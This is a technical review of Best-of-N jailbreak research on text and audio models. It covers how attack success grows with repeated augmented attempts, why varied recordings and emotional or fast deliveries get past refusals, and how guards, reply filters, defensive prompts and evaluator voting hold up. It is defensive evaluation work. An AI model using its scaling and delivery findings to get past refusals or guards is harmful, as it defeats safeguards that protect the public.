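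Suppose the attack succeeds on 40% of requests within 100 attempts and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.3. It still fails on the other 60%, and each tenfold increase in attempts halves that share, so the forecast success rate is 70% at 1,000 attempts and 85% at 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the method on text, using the same 159 HarmBench requests as Hughes and colleagues. They combined three attacks, two target models and two graders, and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that put each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, which conflicts with its detailed results.)

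The attack most relevant to audio is the random text augmentation from the original study. These were its results:

| Target model and grader | Measured at 1,000 | SABER, from 100 | Baseline, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chat-model grader | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
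| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-model grader | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |

SABER's average error here is 2.8 points, higher than its average over all three attacks but far below the baseline's 19 points. This table also contains SABER's largest error in the whole experiment, an estimate about 6 points too low.

The forecasts need only a modest amount of data. In a broader comparison, forecasts for 1,000 attempts had an average error of 2.3 points when based on 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points when based on 200. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9.

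The experiments also show that comparing attacks on a single attempt can mislead developers about which is the greater threat. On GPT-4.1 mini, random augmentation succeeded less often on the first attempt than an attack that uses a trained model to write adversarial endings for prompts. Random augmentation overtook that attack by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, the HarmBench classifier put its success rate at 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other attack.

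The formula can be turned around to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate, $\tau$:

$$N_\tau = n\left(\frac{1-r_n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Using data from 200 attempts per request, Feng, Liu and colleagues predicted that random augmentation would need 466 attempts to reach 95% success on Llama 3.1 8B, and it needed 484. Their predictions were less accurate in their two other published examples, which used a different attack. They predicted 382 attempts when 320 were needed, and 197 when 223 were needed. All three targets were only slightly beyond the range of the data.

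Longer forecasts are fragile because $\alpha$ is in the exponent. Cutting the unbroken share to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many attempts if $\alpha$ is 0.25, but about 2,150 times as many if it is 0.3. A smaller $\alpha$ always means slower growth from a given starting point. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but its formulas are right.)

An evaluator should therefore report a range. In the example above, if the 95% interval for $\alpha$ ran from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast for 10,000 attempts would run from 76% to 90%. This range is still too narrow, because the measured 40% is itself uncertain and the Beta distribution may not hold for requests that nobody has broken.

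Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the distribution to requests grouped by observed success rate, with those that had never been jailbroken in the lowest group. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that the fit is consistently biased downwards because the groups have unequal widths. Feng, Liu and colleagues fit the counts directly, without grouping.

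No one has published a test of SABER on audio. The approach should carry over, since it uses only counts of successes and failures, but a good test would start with the outcome of every attempt at each request. Hughes and colleagues' audio runs stopped at the first success, so they provide one noisy number per request and aren't ideal for fitting $\alpha$.

### When growth becomes exponential

A Beta distribution always includes some requests with $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, but a strong attack might leave no requests that hard. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how the curve changes in that case.

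Suppose the hardest requests have a minimum single-attempt success probability, $p_{\min}$, that is above zero. Each of them survives $N$ attempts with probability of at most $(1-p_{\min})^N$, and so does every easier request. Halder and colleagues showed that the unbroken share for large $N$ is then approximately

$$U_N\approx C\,(1-p_{\min})^N N^{-\nu},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\nu$ describes how rare requests are near the minimum. If $p_{\min}$ is zero, the exponential factor equals 1 and leaves a power law. If $p_{\min}$ is positive, the exponential factor eventually takes over. With a minimum of 1%, for instance, it halves the unbroken share about every 69 attempts.

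The formula also covers the case where a share of requests has a $p$ of exactly zero. Then $p_{\min}$ and $\nu$ are both zero, and the unbroken share settles at a constant.

| Hardest requests in the set | Unbroken share after many attempts |
|---|---|
| Some have $p$ = 0 | Levels off above zero |
| $p$ gets arbitrarily close to 0, but no requests have $p$ = 0 | Falls as a power law |
| All have $p$ above some positive minimum | Falls exponentially |

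Halder and colleagues tested the idea on text models by adding adversarial text to harmful requests and sampling many replies to each. They used GCG, which computes a string of tokens using a model's weights, and AutoDAN, which produces prompts that read more like ordinary language. Without added text, many requests to Llama 3.2 3B had an estimated $p$ of nearly zero. With the GCG string, even the safest requests had a $p$ of about 10%, and the curve bent away from a power law. The curve for one of OpenAI's GPT models stayed close to a power law under the same attack.

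Longer adversarial text tended to make the exponential part stronger on Llama and OLMo models. The researchers built a theory of this effect using spin glasses, which are physical systems of many interacting magnets. In the theory, the added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the model's answers towards an unsafe group. Growth follows a power law when the field is weak and becomes exponential when it is strong. The basic result about $p_{\min}$ doesn't depend on this theory.

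The evidence for the crossover comes mostly from the shapes of curves. A formula with an extra exponential term always fits at least as well as the same formula without it, and numerical limits flattened the ends of some curves, where the two formulas differ most. The experiments also didn't include separate defences or audio.

Hughes and colleagues' audio results suggest that even a strong attack can leave some requests very hard to break. With their spoken preamble, 5.7% of requests to Gemini Flash remained unbroken after 6,000 attempts. If the preamble had given every request a success probability $p$ of at least 0.1% per attempt, no more than about 0.25% should have remained unbroken. Some of the runs counted as unbroken may have stopped early because of a false success, so the true share of hard requests could be smaller.

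Changing the words can shift the curve much more than changing the sound. In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues left the sound unchanged and used a randomly chosen preamble from their collection of 164 on each attempt. On Gemini Flash, this succeeded on half the requests within three attempts and 90% within 26, and peaked at 98%. On Gemini Pro, it took 31 attempts to succeed on half and peaked at 74%. A forecast based on one kind of variation therefore shouldn't be applied to an attacker who uses another.

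### Does every request eventually break?

Hughes and colleagues wrote that their scaling trends indicate that Best-of-N jailbreaking may eventually break any request, though they called for tests with many more attempts. Their power law implies that the success rate approaches 100% as $N$ grows, because $aN^{-b}$ approaches zero. But the formula fits up to 10,000 attempts and may not hold beyond them. If $p$ is zero for some requests, the success rate will stay below 100% no matter how many attempts are made.

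The same measurements can fit both possibilities. In the invented example, success is 30% at 100 attempts and 50% at 1,000. Suppose that 40% of requests can never break, and that the unbroken share of the other 60% falls as a power law. If half of the breakable requests are still unbroken at 100 attempts and a sixth at 1,000, this model matches both measurements. It predicts 57% success at 10,000 attempts and never exceeds 60%. The ordinary power law predicts 67% at 10,000 attempts and 88% at a million.

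Results for individual requests don't settle the matter either. If 7,200 attempts at a request all fail, the 95% upper limit on its $p$ is about 3/7,200, or 1 in 2,400. At that limit, at least one of another 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The chance would be only 1% if $p$ were one in a million, and zero if $p$ were zero.

In practice, $p$ can be zero. Many services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some answers impossible, and a guard may block every version of a request. Without these obstacles, $p$ is positive at any temperature above 0, because the standard sampling formula gives every token, and therefore every possible answer, some probability. But $p$ may still be too small for an attacker to succeed in a lifetime of attempts, for example when the model doesn't know the instructions requested and could produce useful ones only by extraordinary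 luck. A positive $p$ therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed within a practical number of attempts.

False successes can make the claim look true when it is false. If they occur at random, even requests that the model always refuses have a measured $p$ above zero, so the measured curve rises to 100%, approaching it exponentially at the end.

An evaluator could test this more directly by continuing to attack the unbroken requests. On Gemini Pro, 65 of the 159 audio requests had no confirmed success after the main experiment. The evaluator could take 20 of these that had received all 7,200 attempts and continue each to 72,000, which would need at most 1.3 million more queries. If the unbroken share falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.3, about 10 of the 20 should break. If only one or two did, that would be good evidence of a ceiling, or at least of requests much harder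 to break than the power law predicts.

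## Why varied repetition gets past refusals

On each attempt in a Best-of-N test, the model receives a different recording and samples its reply at random. Either the change in the recording or the random sampling could produce the occasional harmful answer. A developer can remove much of the randomness in replies by lowering the temperature, but that won't make the model respond consistently to altered sound.

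### Altered recordings compared with plain repetition

Hughes and colleagues separated the effect of augmentation from that of repetition by comparing 500 augmented attempts at each request with 500 attempts using the unaltered recording, sampled at temperature 1. Augmentation succeeded on 3 times as many requests on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many on Gemini Pro. For typed requests, it succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many across three models. Success also rose more steeply with the number of attempts when the inputs were augmented.

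Repeating a request unchanged still got past some refusals, so randomness in the model's replies is sometimes enough on its own. Nguyen and colleagues found the same when they repeated text requests unchanged.

Some simple mathematics shows why variety helps. Let $q$ be the chance that one particular recording gets a harmful answer. The single-attempt success probability $p$ is the average of $q$ over all the augmented versions of a request. If an attacker makes a new version for every attempt, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. If the attacker picks one version at random and sends it $N$ times, the probability of failure is the average of $(1-q)^N$, which is never smaller:

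$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^N\right] \ge (1-p)^N.$$

The two sides are equal for $N$ above 1 only if every version has the same $q$. Suppose that 1 version in 100 works half the time and the rest never work, so $p$ is 0.5%. Sending 500 new versions succeeds 92% of the time. Sending one randomly chosen version 500 times succeeds only 1% of the time, because the attacker has a 99% chance of picking a version that never works.

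Augmentation could also help by raising the average $p$ above that of the original recording, and the 3-fold and 4.75-fold gains could come from this, from variety, or from both. Success grew much more slowly in a test with constant augmentations, which left speed, pitch and volume normal and kept the background sounds at one moderate level. The model still received altered sound in that test, so the slower growth suggests that variety is the main cause. However, the team tried only one constant setting, and it may have been a poor one.

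### Lowering the temperature

Hughes and colleagues also reran the attack at temperature 0. For typed requests, the final success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, the smallest drop, and by 27.7 points on Gemini Pro, the largest. Repeating the same request unchanged 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate, except on Gemini Pro. Changes to a typed request can therefore supply most of the variation the attack needs.

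Lowering the temperature hurt the audio attack more than the text attack. The team suggests that commercial services filter incoming audio, which would weaken the augmentations and leave the attack more dependent on randomness in the model's replies. This is plausible, but the audio test stopped at 1,200 attempts and the text test at 10,000, and the gap might have narrowed with more audio attempts. An evaluator could test the explanation on an open model without an audio filter.

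Raising the temperature further didn't help the attacker. On Gemini Flash, the audio attack worked better at temperature 1 than at 1.2.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the audio attack harder but doesn't stop it. Each new recording is still a new input, and the model's most likely answer to one of them may be harmful.

### Replaying successful recordings

The attack often succeeds with recordings that don't reliably get past a model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues replayed each successful recording 200 times to Gemini Flash at temperature 1. On average, the replays got a harmful answer about 15% of the time, compared with 30% for text attacks and 25% for images. A few recordings worked often, but the median success rate for audio was only about 2%. For many of the successful recordings, a refusal was still the most likely reply.

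But even a low replay rate can be far above the average for altered recordings. Recordings with a high $q$ are more likely to succeed, so they are overrepresented among the successes. For a single request, the expected replay rate of the first success is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]} = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p}.$$

If every version had the same $q$, the replay rate would equal $p$. In the example above, the replay rate is 50%, even though $p$ is 0.5%. A replay rate well above $p$ is therefore evidence that the recording itself matters.

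The team's other data give a rough value for $p$. They tested 480 fixed combinations on each of 159 requests, which took 76,320 recordings, and later analysed 902 successes from this kind of test. If those successes came from one model and one set of voices, the average success rate was about 1.2%, and the replayed recordings succeeded about 12 times as often.

Easy requests could account for some of that difference. A request that breaks half the time will have a high replay rate whichever recording the team saved. To find out how much depended on the exact recording, the team made small changes and sent the new versions to Gemini Flash:

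| Recording sent | Average rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| The same file | 14.57% |
| A new file made with the same settings | 9.66% |
| "Please" and "thanks" added to the request | 2.45% |
| Request sped up by 10% before augmentation | About a tenth of the original rate |

Most of the advantage disappeared when the recording changed slightly. None of these changes makes a request much easier or harder to refuse, so the rate would have stayed high if the 14.57% had come mainly from easy requests.

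Remaking the file with the same settings cut the success rate by a third, even though the new file differed from the original only through randomness in the speed-changing software. A listener couldn't hear the difference, and a speech recogniser would probably produce the same transcript.

This sensitivity also explains why an attacker gains little from refining a recording that has worked. Refinement requires similar recordings to have similar success rates, but here a small change usually made the recording less effective, so drawing a new one at random is more productive.

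Replaying saved attacks is a poor way for a defender to test a fix. Almost any change to the system's audio processing could stop those exact files from working while leaving the model just as vulnerable to new ones. The test needs enough fresh recordings to estimate $p$ again.

### Searching for an augmentation that works on every request

None of the 480 combinations of augmentations worked on more than 4% of requests on either Gemini Flash or Gemini Pro, so an attacker couldn't save attempts by using one of them for most requests.

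Even the best combination's 4% success rate may be luck. At the average rate of 1.2%, a typical combination would work on about two of the 159 requests. If all 480 combinations were equally good, the best one would still work on about six or seven requests by chance, or roughly 4%. The result is therefore no evidence that any combination is better than the others in general.

More deliberate searches did little better. Stacking the most promising single changes succeeded at most 5% of the time on Gemini Flash and 8% on Gemini Pro. The greedy search, which kept the best of up to 50 candidate changes at each step, raised success on its 60 training requests but levelled off after 12 steps. On new requests, most versions of the search did worse than unaltered audio.

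The greedy search can easily pick a candidate that did well by chance. Suppose each of 60 requests has a 30% chance of succeeding, whichever candidate the attacker uses. The measured success rate would vary by about 6 points from one candidate to the next. The best of 50 equally good candidates would look about 13 points better than average, and this advantage would disappear on new requests.

The evolutionary search failed even on borderline requests, which the team chose because they succeeded 40% to 60% of the time under repeated sampling. The team considers this result preliminary and suggests that access to token probabilities might help the search, since they give more detail than success or failure alone.

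Hughes and colleagues then tried to predict which recordings would succeed. They trained classifiers on 1,804 recordings, half of them successful, using the six augmentation settings and a numerical description of the original audio from Whisper's encoder. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.65 with both inputs and 0.68 with only the augmentation settings.

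The description couldn't help much because the team had included equal numbers of successes and failures for every request, leaving only a weak general effect of the settings. Even 0.68 may be too high, since the same 480 combinations could appear in both the training and test data. A filter that looked only for suspicious speeds, pitches and noise levels would therefore miss many attacks or block a lot of harmless audio.

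The team also found no link between the settings that worked and the topic of the request. Whisper's embeddings of the altered recordings didn't separate successes from failures either, but the team had compressed them to three dimensions, which could have removed a real difference. Whisper may also respond to different features than Gemini does.

These negative results apply to changes in the waveform. Changes in delivery can work across many more requests, at least on some models. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, had one synthetic voice read 95 harmful requests in several ways without changing the words. With one attempt per request, these were the results on Qwen2-Audio:

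| Delivery | Requests broken, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Panicked | 38 |

Qian and Li made all the recordings equally loud and excluded requests with transcription error rates of 5% or more, so poor intelligibility is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-4o was much more resistant than Qwen2-Audio. Trying each request in six deliveries, including one in a different voice, got past refusals for 15 of the 95 requests on GPT-4o and 44 on Qwen2-Audio.

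The result is hard to reconcile with *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, where nearly every edit made attacks on Qwen2-Audio less successful, though the studies used different requests, voices and graders. Some models may still have a broadly effective change, and testing a few fixed deliveries before starting a long random search takes little effort.

### Random variation and rare harmful answers

Hughes and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to the randomness that augmentation adds. Harmful answers are rare after safety training but still possible, and varied inputs make the model's responses vary enough to include some of them. The low replay rates, the lack of a universal augmentation and the weak classifiers all fit this account.

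Nguyen and colleagues call a similar idea ["probabilistic suppression"], meaning that safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely without ruling it out. They present this as a hypothesis about behaviour, and their experiment doesn't show what knowledge remains in the model.

"Randomness" could mean that altering a recording slightly changes the odds on every attempt, or that it moves the model into a state where it is much more likely to comply. To distinguish these, an evaluator has to make many altered versions and collect many replies to each one. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) did this for text, using up to 100 altered versions of each request and 300 replies to each version in its main experiments. The paper also disputes that success follows a true power law.

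Biroli models the chance that one altered request gets a harmful answer as

$$q = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T},$$

with a maximum of 1. Here $\alpha$ is a fixed barrier for the request, $\eta$ is an extra barrier drawn at random for each altered version, and $T$ is the temperature. A lucky alteration has a small $\eta$, but even the luckiest can't raise $q$ above $e^{-\alpha}$.

In this model, getting another reply to the same altered request at first helps about as much as altering the request again, but the returns diminish after roughly $e^{\alpha}$ replies. With Biroli's average values of $\alpha$, that is about 15 replies for Gemma 2 9B, 6 for Qwen2.5 3B and fewer than 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Almost all the useful variation on Llama therefore comes from changing the input.

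Biroli also used a simple linear predictor to estimate success from Qwen2.5 3B's internal state after the model had processed an altered request but before it wrote anything. The predictor explained 69% of the variation in success among altered versions of the same request. This suggests that, in text, an alteration can largely determine how likely the model is to comply before it starts writing.

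That finding calls for some caution. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the words, which requires access to the model, although a smaller test with altered characters gave a similar pattern. The main grader was also unreliable. Human reviewers judged only 14% of the Qwen2.5 3B replies it flagged to be harmful, so the predictor may partly have learned when the model would produce a reply that the grader would flag. The formula also gives a success rate of zero at temperature 0, where Hughes and colleagues' text attack still worked well.

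The replay and small-change tests suggest the same for audio, since success depended on the exact file. But no one has published a test of an audio model that samples many replies to each of many recordings, so we don't know how much of the success comes from changing the recording and how much from randomness in the replies.

### Sounds outside the range of safety training

A second explanation is that safety training covers mostly ordinary speech, so refusals become less reliable when a recording sounds unusual. Hughes and colleagues suggested this after finding that the augmentation settings that worked tended to cluster. This is weak evidence, because their clustering method always divides data into the requested number of groups. A better test would check whether successful settings make recordings sound less like ordinary speech than failed ones do.

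Some other results don't fit a simple version of this explanation. Single changes had little effect over wide ranges, and a moderate spread of random changes worked better than a wide one. These results don't rule it out, because extreme changes could fail by making the speech harder to understand. The two files that sounded identical are a bigger problem, because both were about equally far from ordinary speech but one succeeded a third less often than the other.

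Unusual sound might instead make the model's refusals erratic, so that tiny differences decide whether it refuses. Random variation and gaps in training would then be parts of the same explanation. Qian and Li's results give this some support, because panicked or angry speech may be rare in safety training. But the developers of Qwen2-Audio may also have trained it to respond helpfully to distress, which would lower refusals for another reason. Measuring refusals before and after adding panicked requests to the safety training would be more informative than testing more speeds and pitches.

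### Text safety training that carries over imperfectly

The third explanation is that a model learns most of its refusals from text and applies them less reliably to speech. Recent evidence gives this only limited support for clean, plain requests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that leading models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and that their safeguards weakened mainly when the risk lay in the voice or the background. That weakness doesn't apply directly to most Best-of-N tests, where the harmful content is in the words. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found small differences that varied by model, with Phi-4 giving more toxic replies to audio and Qwen2 to text.

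Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, tested five models that accept both text and speech. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, replies to plain harmful requests scored only 0.04 when the requests were typed and 0.05 when they were spoken. But 26% of replies to spoken requests had no refusal phrase, compared with 10% for typed ones. Some of the additional replies without a refusal phrase could be misunderstandings, so the difference doesn't show that the models were close to complying.

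Chen and colleagues also explain when behaviour should carry over. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the KL divergence between a model's internal states for speech and for matching text. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical. The probability of an unsafe answer can then differ by no more than

$$\left|P_{\text{speech}}-P_{\text{text}}\right| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

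If speech and text produce nearly the same internal state, both refusals learned from text and successful text jailbreaks should carry over to speech. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a set of persuasive jailbreaks had an estimated divergence of 0.02, for which the limit allows a difference of 10 percentage points between text and speech. Their harmfulness scores were 0.84 in text and 0.75 in speech. On InteractiveOmni, the estimated divergence was 3.40, too large for the formula to set a useful limit, and the scores fell from 0.83 in text to 0.35 in speech. Poor carry-over can therefore make a model safer against some spoken attacks.

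Even a divergence as low as 0.02 gives little protection from repeated attempts. A difference of 10 percentage points is more than enough for $p$ to rise from 0.1% in text to 1% in speech. Over 500 attempts, this increase would raise the chance of at least one success from 39% to 99%. Tests that find nearly equal refusal rates for speech and text can easily miss such a small increase in $p$.

Other results do suggest weaknesses specific to speech. Of the 164 preambles that Hughes and colleagues collected, 44 worked on more than 10% of requests to Gemini Flash when spoken but on none when typed. A preamble's success in speech correlated at only 0.26 with its success in text on the same model. Its success in speech on one Gemini model correlated at 0.50 with its success in speech on the other. The team grouped the preambles by wording and meaning but couldn't explain the difference.

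Two other studies suggest how refusals could fail even when a model understands the request. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that extra training on harmless audio left models able to detect harmful content but less likely to refuse it. The training didn't change the audio encoders, so the drop in refusals must have come from later in the system. *SARSteer* tried to strengthen refusals by adjusting a model's internal state. Adjustments derived from spoken requests failed, and the paper concluded that the refusal signal has to come from text.

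Neither study tested whether random augmentation interferes with refusals in the same way. An evaluator could check by taking a sample of recordings that got past refusals and having the model transcribe each one and classify the request as harmful or harmless. If the model gets both right, training it to recognize speech more accurately won't fix the problem.

A defender can compare all three explanations in one experiment by sending the typed request, the clean recording and many altered recordings to the same model and collecting the same number of replies to each. If the typed request often succeeded, the model's refusals would be weak in general. If the model usually refused the typed request but complied with the clean recording much more often, its refusals would be carrying over poorly to speech. If most of the successes came from a few altered recordings, the model would be too sensitive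 to small changes in sound, and lowering the temperature would not fix most of the weakness.

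## Screening requests and replies

A guard gives a defender a second chance to stop a jailbreak attempt that the model fails to refuse. Its effectiveness against repeated attempts depends on whether its mistakes are spread over all requests or concentrated on a few.

Suppose a guard has the same chance, $g$, of blocking each attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The single-attempt success probability falls from $p$ to $p(1-g)$, so an attacker needs about $1/(1-g)$ times as many attempts to do equally well. If the guard blocks 90% of these attempts, the attack takes about ten times as many attempts but can still succeed. Another guard might block every version of nine requests in ten and no version of the tenth. It may also stop 90% of single attempts, but repeating any of the nine blocked requests will never succeed. A test with one attempt per request can't show this difference between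 the guards.

### Where a screen can sit

A guard can examine the incoming audio, a transcript of it, or the model's reply.

An audio guard works on the recording itself, so it can use tone of voice and background sounds as well as words. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that averages the output of a Whisper encoder over the whole recording and passes the average to a small network, which estimates the probability that the request is malicious. This takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor.

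An audio guard receives the same altered sound as the model, so an augmentation can mislead both. When Ranjan and colleagues tested their guard on 947 recordings, it missed 7 of the 300 malicious ones. Four of those seven had loud background noise, and two lasted less than two seconds. The only safe recording it flagged had a non-native accent and two people talking at once. Voice actors recorded all the clips in English in studios, and the team did not measure how echo, phone compression or poor microphones affect the guard.

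A transcript guard checks only the words from the speech recogniser, so it can't use tone of voice or background sounds. However, altering the sound changes the guard's input only when the recogniser makes an error.

Feng and colleagues' transcription check gives a rough idea of how often that could happen. Their mildly altered recordings had an average word error rate of 0.019. If errors were independent, a 14-word request would produce a perfect transcript about 76% of the time, so a guard would receive about five imperfect transcripts in 20 attempts. Most of those would still make the request obvious. Stronger distortion would give the attacker more chances.

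A reply guard can catch an attack without recognising it, because harmful help has to appear in the reply for the attack to succeed, whatever accent, language or noise the attacker used. But a reply such as "yes, that amount is enough" may look harmless without the request, so the guard should ideally read both. The guard may also miss harmful help in a language it handles badly. In voice products, a model can start speaking before it has finished composing its answer, so the service must either delay the speech until the guard has checked it or interrupt a reply that the user has already partly heard.

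Developers can also add a defensive prompt, which tells the model to refuse harmful requests. This needs no second model, but it still relies on the model under attack to refuse.

### An audio guard and a defensive prompt

Feng and colleagues tested the guard by Ranjan and colleagues, which they call VoiceShield, and a defensive prompt on the same ten open models and 100 harmful requests as in their attack experiments. These are the average attack success rates, with the benign refusal rate in the last row:

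| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, 1 attempt | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Instructions to ignore the rules, 1 attempt | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Fictional framing, 1 attempt | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried among harmless tasks, 1 attempt | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Signal augmentation, 20 attempts | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Speaker variation, 20 attempts | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
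| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield almost eliminated the attack that tells the model to ignore its rules, but barely affected the speaker variation attack. Its training data probably explains much of this difference. The malicious examples were mainly attacks on voice systems, such as attempts to override instructions or extract passwords, rather than requests for help with fraud or weapons.

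Other figures in the study suggest that the guard seldom detected the harmful requests even without augmentation. With VoiceShield switched on, 87 of the 200 plain requests (100 harmful and 100 harmless) were refused on all ten models. The guard itself blocked 46% of those 87, or about 40. Since the benign refusal rate rose by 13.6 points, at least 14 of the blocked requests must have been harmless. The guard therefore blocked at most 26 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 98% of the malicious recordings in its developers' own test.

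The guard was trained only on English, and about six in seven of the speaker-variation recordings were in other languages. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard doesn't cover the range of voices the attack searches. The 44.1% figure may reflect the guard's lack of language coverage more than its ability to handle accents or emotion in English.

The defensive prompt cut attack success by 79% for speaker variation and 90% for signal augmentation, but the average model then refused almost half of the harmless requests. All ten models answered 23 of the 200 plain requests without a defence, and only two with the prompt.

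With the prompt, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell by about a third, while the success rate of plain harmful requests fell by 96%. The prompt therefore made the models more cautious, but it also helped them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It is unknown how well the prompt would work over thousands of attempts, or on a service that samples its replies.

### Reply filters under 600 attempts

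Peng and colleagues tested reply filters with many more attempts. They put two filters and three defensive prompts on 12 audio models and gave each request up to 600 randomly augmented versions:

| Defence | Type | Plain speech, 1 attempt | Best-of-N, 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Reply filter | 0.4% | 37.8% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Reply filter | 12.6% | 42.0% |
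| JailbreakBench | Defensive prompt | 11.9% | 40.8% |
| FigStep | Defensive prompt | 9.2% | 30.4% |
| AdaShield | Defensive prompt | 9.4% | 30.2% |

When the attacker made one attempt with plain speech, Llama Guard cut the success rate by 98%, far more than any other defence. Against Best-of-N it cut the rate by only 30%, less than two of the prompts did. A developer who chose a defence from the single-attempt results would therefore have picked the wrong one for Best-of-N.

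The defences also slowed the attack. Among requests on which it eventually succeeded, the average number of attempts rose from 57.7 with no defence to 105.5 with AdaShield and 118.1 with Azure's filter.

Peng and colleagues used 455 spoken multiple-choice questions to test how the defenses affect ordinary users. AdaShield lowered accuracy by up to 6.3%, while the reply filters had little effect. However, answers to general-knowledge questions contain almost nothing that a filter would block. Harmless questions about medicines, crime or security would be a harder test.

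The grader in such a test must differ from the filter. If Llama Guard did both jobs, it would block every reply it could flag, and the measured success rate would be zero no matter how many harmful replies it missed. Peng and colleagues avoided this by grading with GPT-4o.

### Asking an evaluator several times

Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, tried to make a text screen more reliable by asking it the same question repeatedly. Their method, DATDP, sends each prompt to an evaluator model before the target model receives it. The evaluator reasons in writing, then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the prompt could be dangerous to answer or an attempt to trick the model.

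Each yes vote adds two points and each no vote subtracts one. A positive total blocks the prompt, which happens when more than a third of the votes are yes. The minimum is nine yes votes out of 25 with Llama 3 8B as the evaluator, and two out of five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Voting reduces an evaluator's random errors but can worsen its consistent ones. Suppose the evaluator flags a certain prompt 60% of the time. A single vote would let the prompt through 40% of the time, while 25 independent votes would let it through only 0.4% of the time. But if the attacker finds a version that the evaluator flags only 20% of the time, a single vote would let it through 80% of the time and 25 votes would let it through 95% of the time.

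Armstrong and colleagues tested DATDP on several collections of text prompts:

| Prompts | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1,045 successful jailbreaks from the original Best-of-N study | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 successful jailbreaks from their own replication | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 159 harmful requests without augmentation | 100% | 98.7% |
| 250 ordinary harmless prompts | 0% | 0.4% |

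When used only to judge the prompts, Llama classified 99.8% of them as dangerous, even though the same model had answered them as an assistant when it was the target in the replication.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the evaluator lets through a constant 0.3% or so of prompts, and estimate that this makes the attack roughly 500 times harder. (A 0.3% leak would make it about 330 times harder, and a 0.2% leak 500 times.) Even if it were 500 times harder, a determined attacker would have some success. In the original study, text attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on 88.7% of requests within 10,000 attempts. If the evaluator divided the effective number of attempts by 500, those 10,000 attempts would be equivalent to 20 undefended ones, which would succeed on about 27% of requests according to the power law fitted to GPT-4o's results.

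### Why past attacks are a weak test

The successful prompts in these collections had got past a target model with no evaluator in front of it, so they weren't selected for getting past an evaluator too. An attacker facing the complete system would keep sampling new versions until one passed both, and would probably change the wording too. DATDP also returns an error message when it blocks a prompt, so the attacker learns which part of the system to work on.

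The sampling also favours the defence. Armstrong and colleagues drew their 1,000 replicated jailbreaks at random from 26,946 successful prompts. A request jailbroken by hundreds of prompts contributed far more to that pool than a request jailbroken by only one, so the sample may be a poor test of the evaluator on hard requests.

The argument for the defence is that hiding a request from the evaluator conflicts with getting the target to help. The target has to understand a request to help with it, and the evaluator should also be able to recognise a request that the target can understand. This is convincing for scrambled letters, but less so for fictional framing, where a model can understand every word and still misjudge the purpose.

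A stronger test would run the whole Best-of-N loop against the target and evaluator together. An attempt would count as a success only if it got past the evaluator and drew a harmful answer. Human testers could then rewrite the requests after seeing what the system blocks.

### Adapting DATDP to speech

Armstrong and colleagues tested only text and left audio to future work. In a speech version, the evaluator would need to receive either a transcript or the recording. If it receives a transcript, all 25 votes share any transcription error, so adding votes won't correct it. Transcripts from two or three different recognisers would help if the recognisers make different mistakes. If the evaluator receives the recording, an alteration that affects the target model might also affect the evaluator, especially if both use the same audio encoder.

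A speech evaluator also couldn't rely on signs of augmentation, which may help a text evaluator spot attacks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes a typed prompt look more suspicious, which could be why the Llama evaluator missed 2 of the 159 unaltered requests but hardly any of the scrambled ones. Few honest users type random capitals in the middle of words, but many speak in noisy rooms. An evaluator that treated noise as a sign of an attack would block those people, and one that read a clean transcript couldn't detect the noise.

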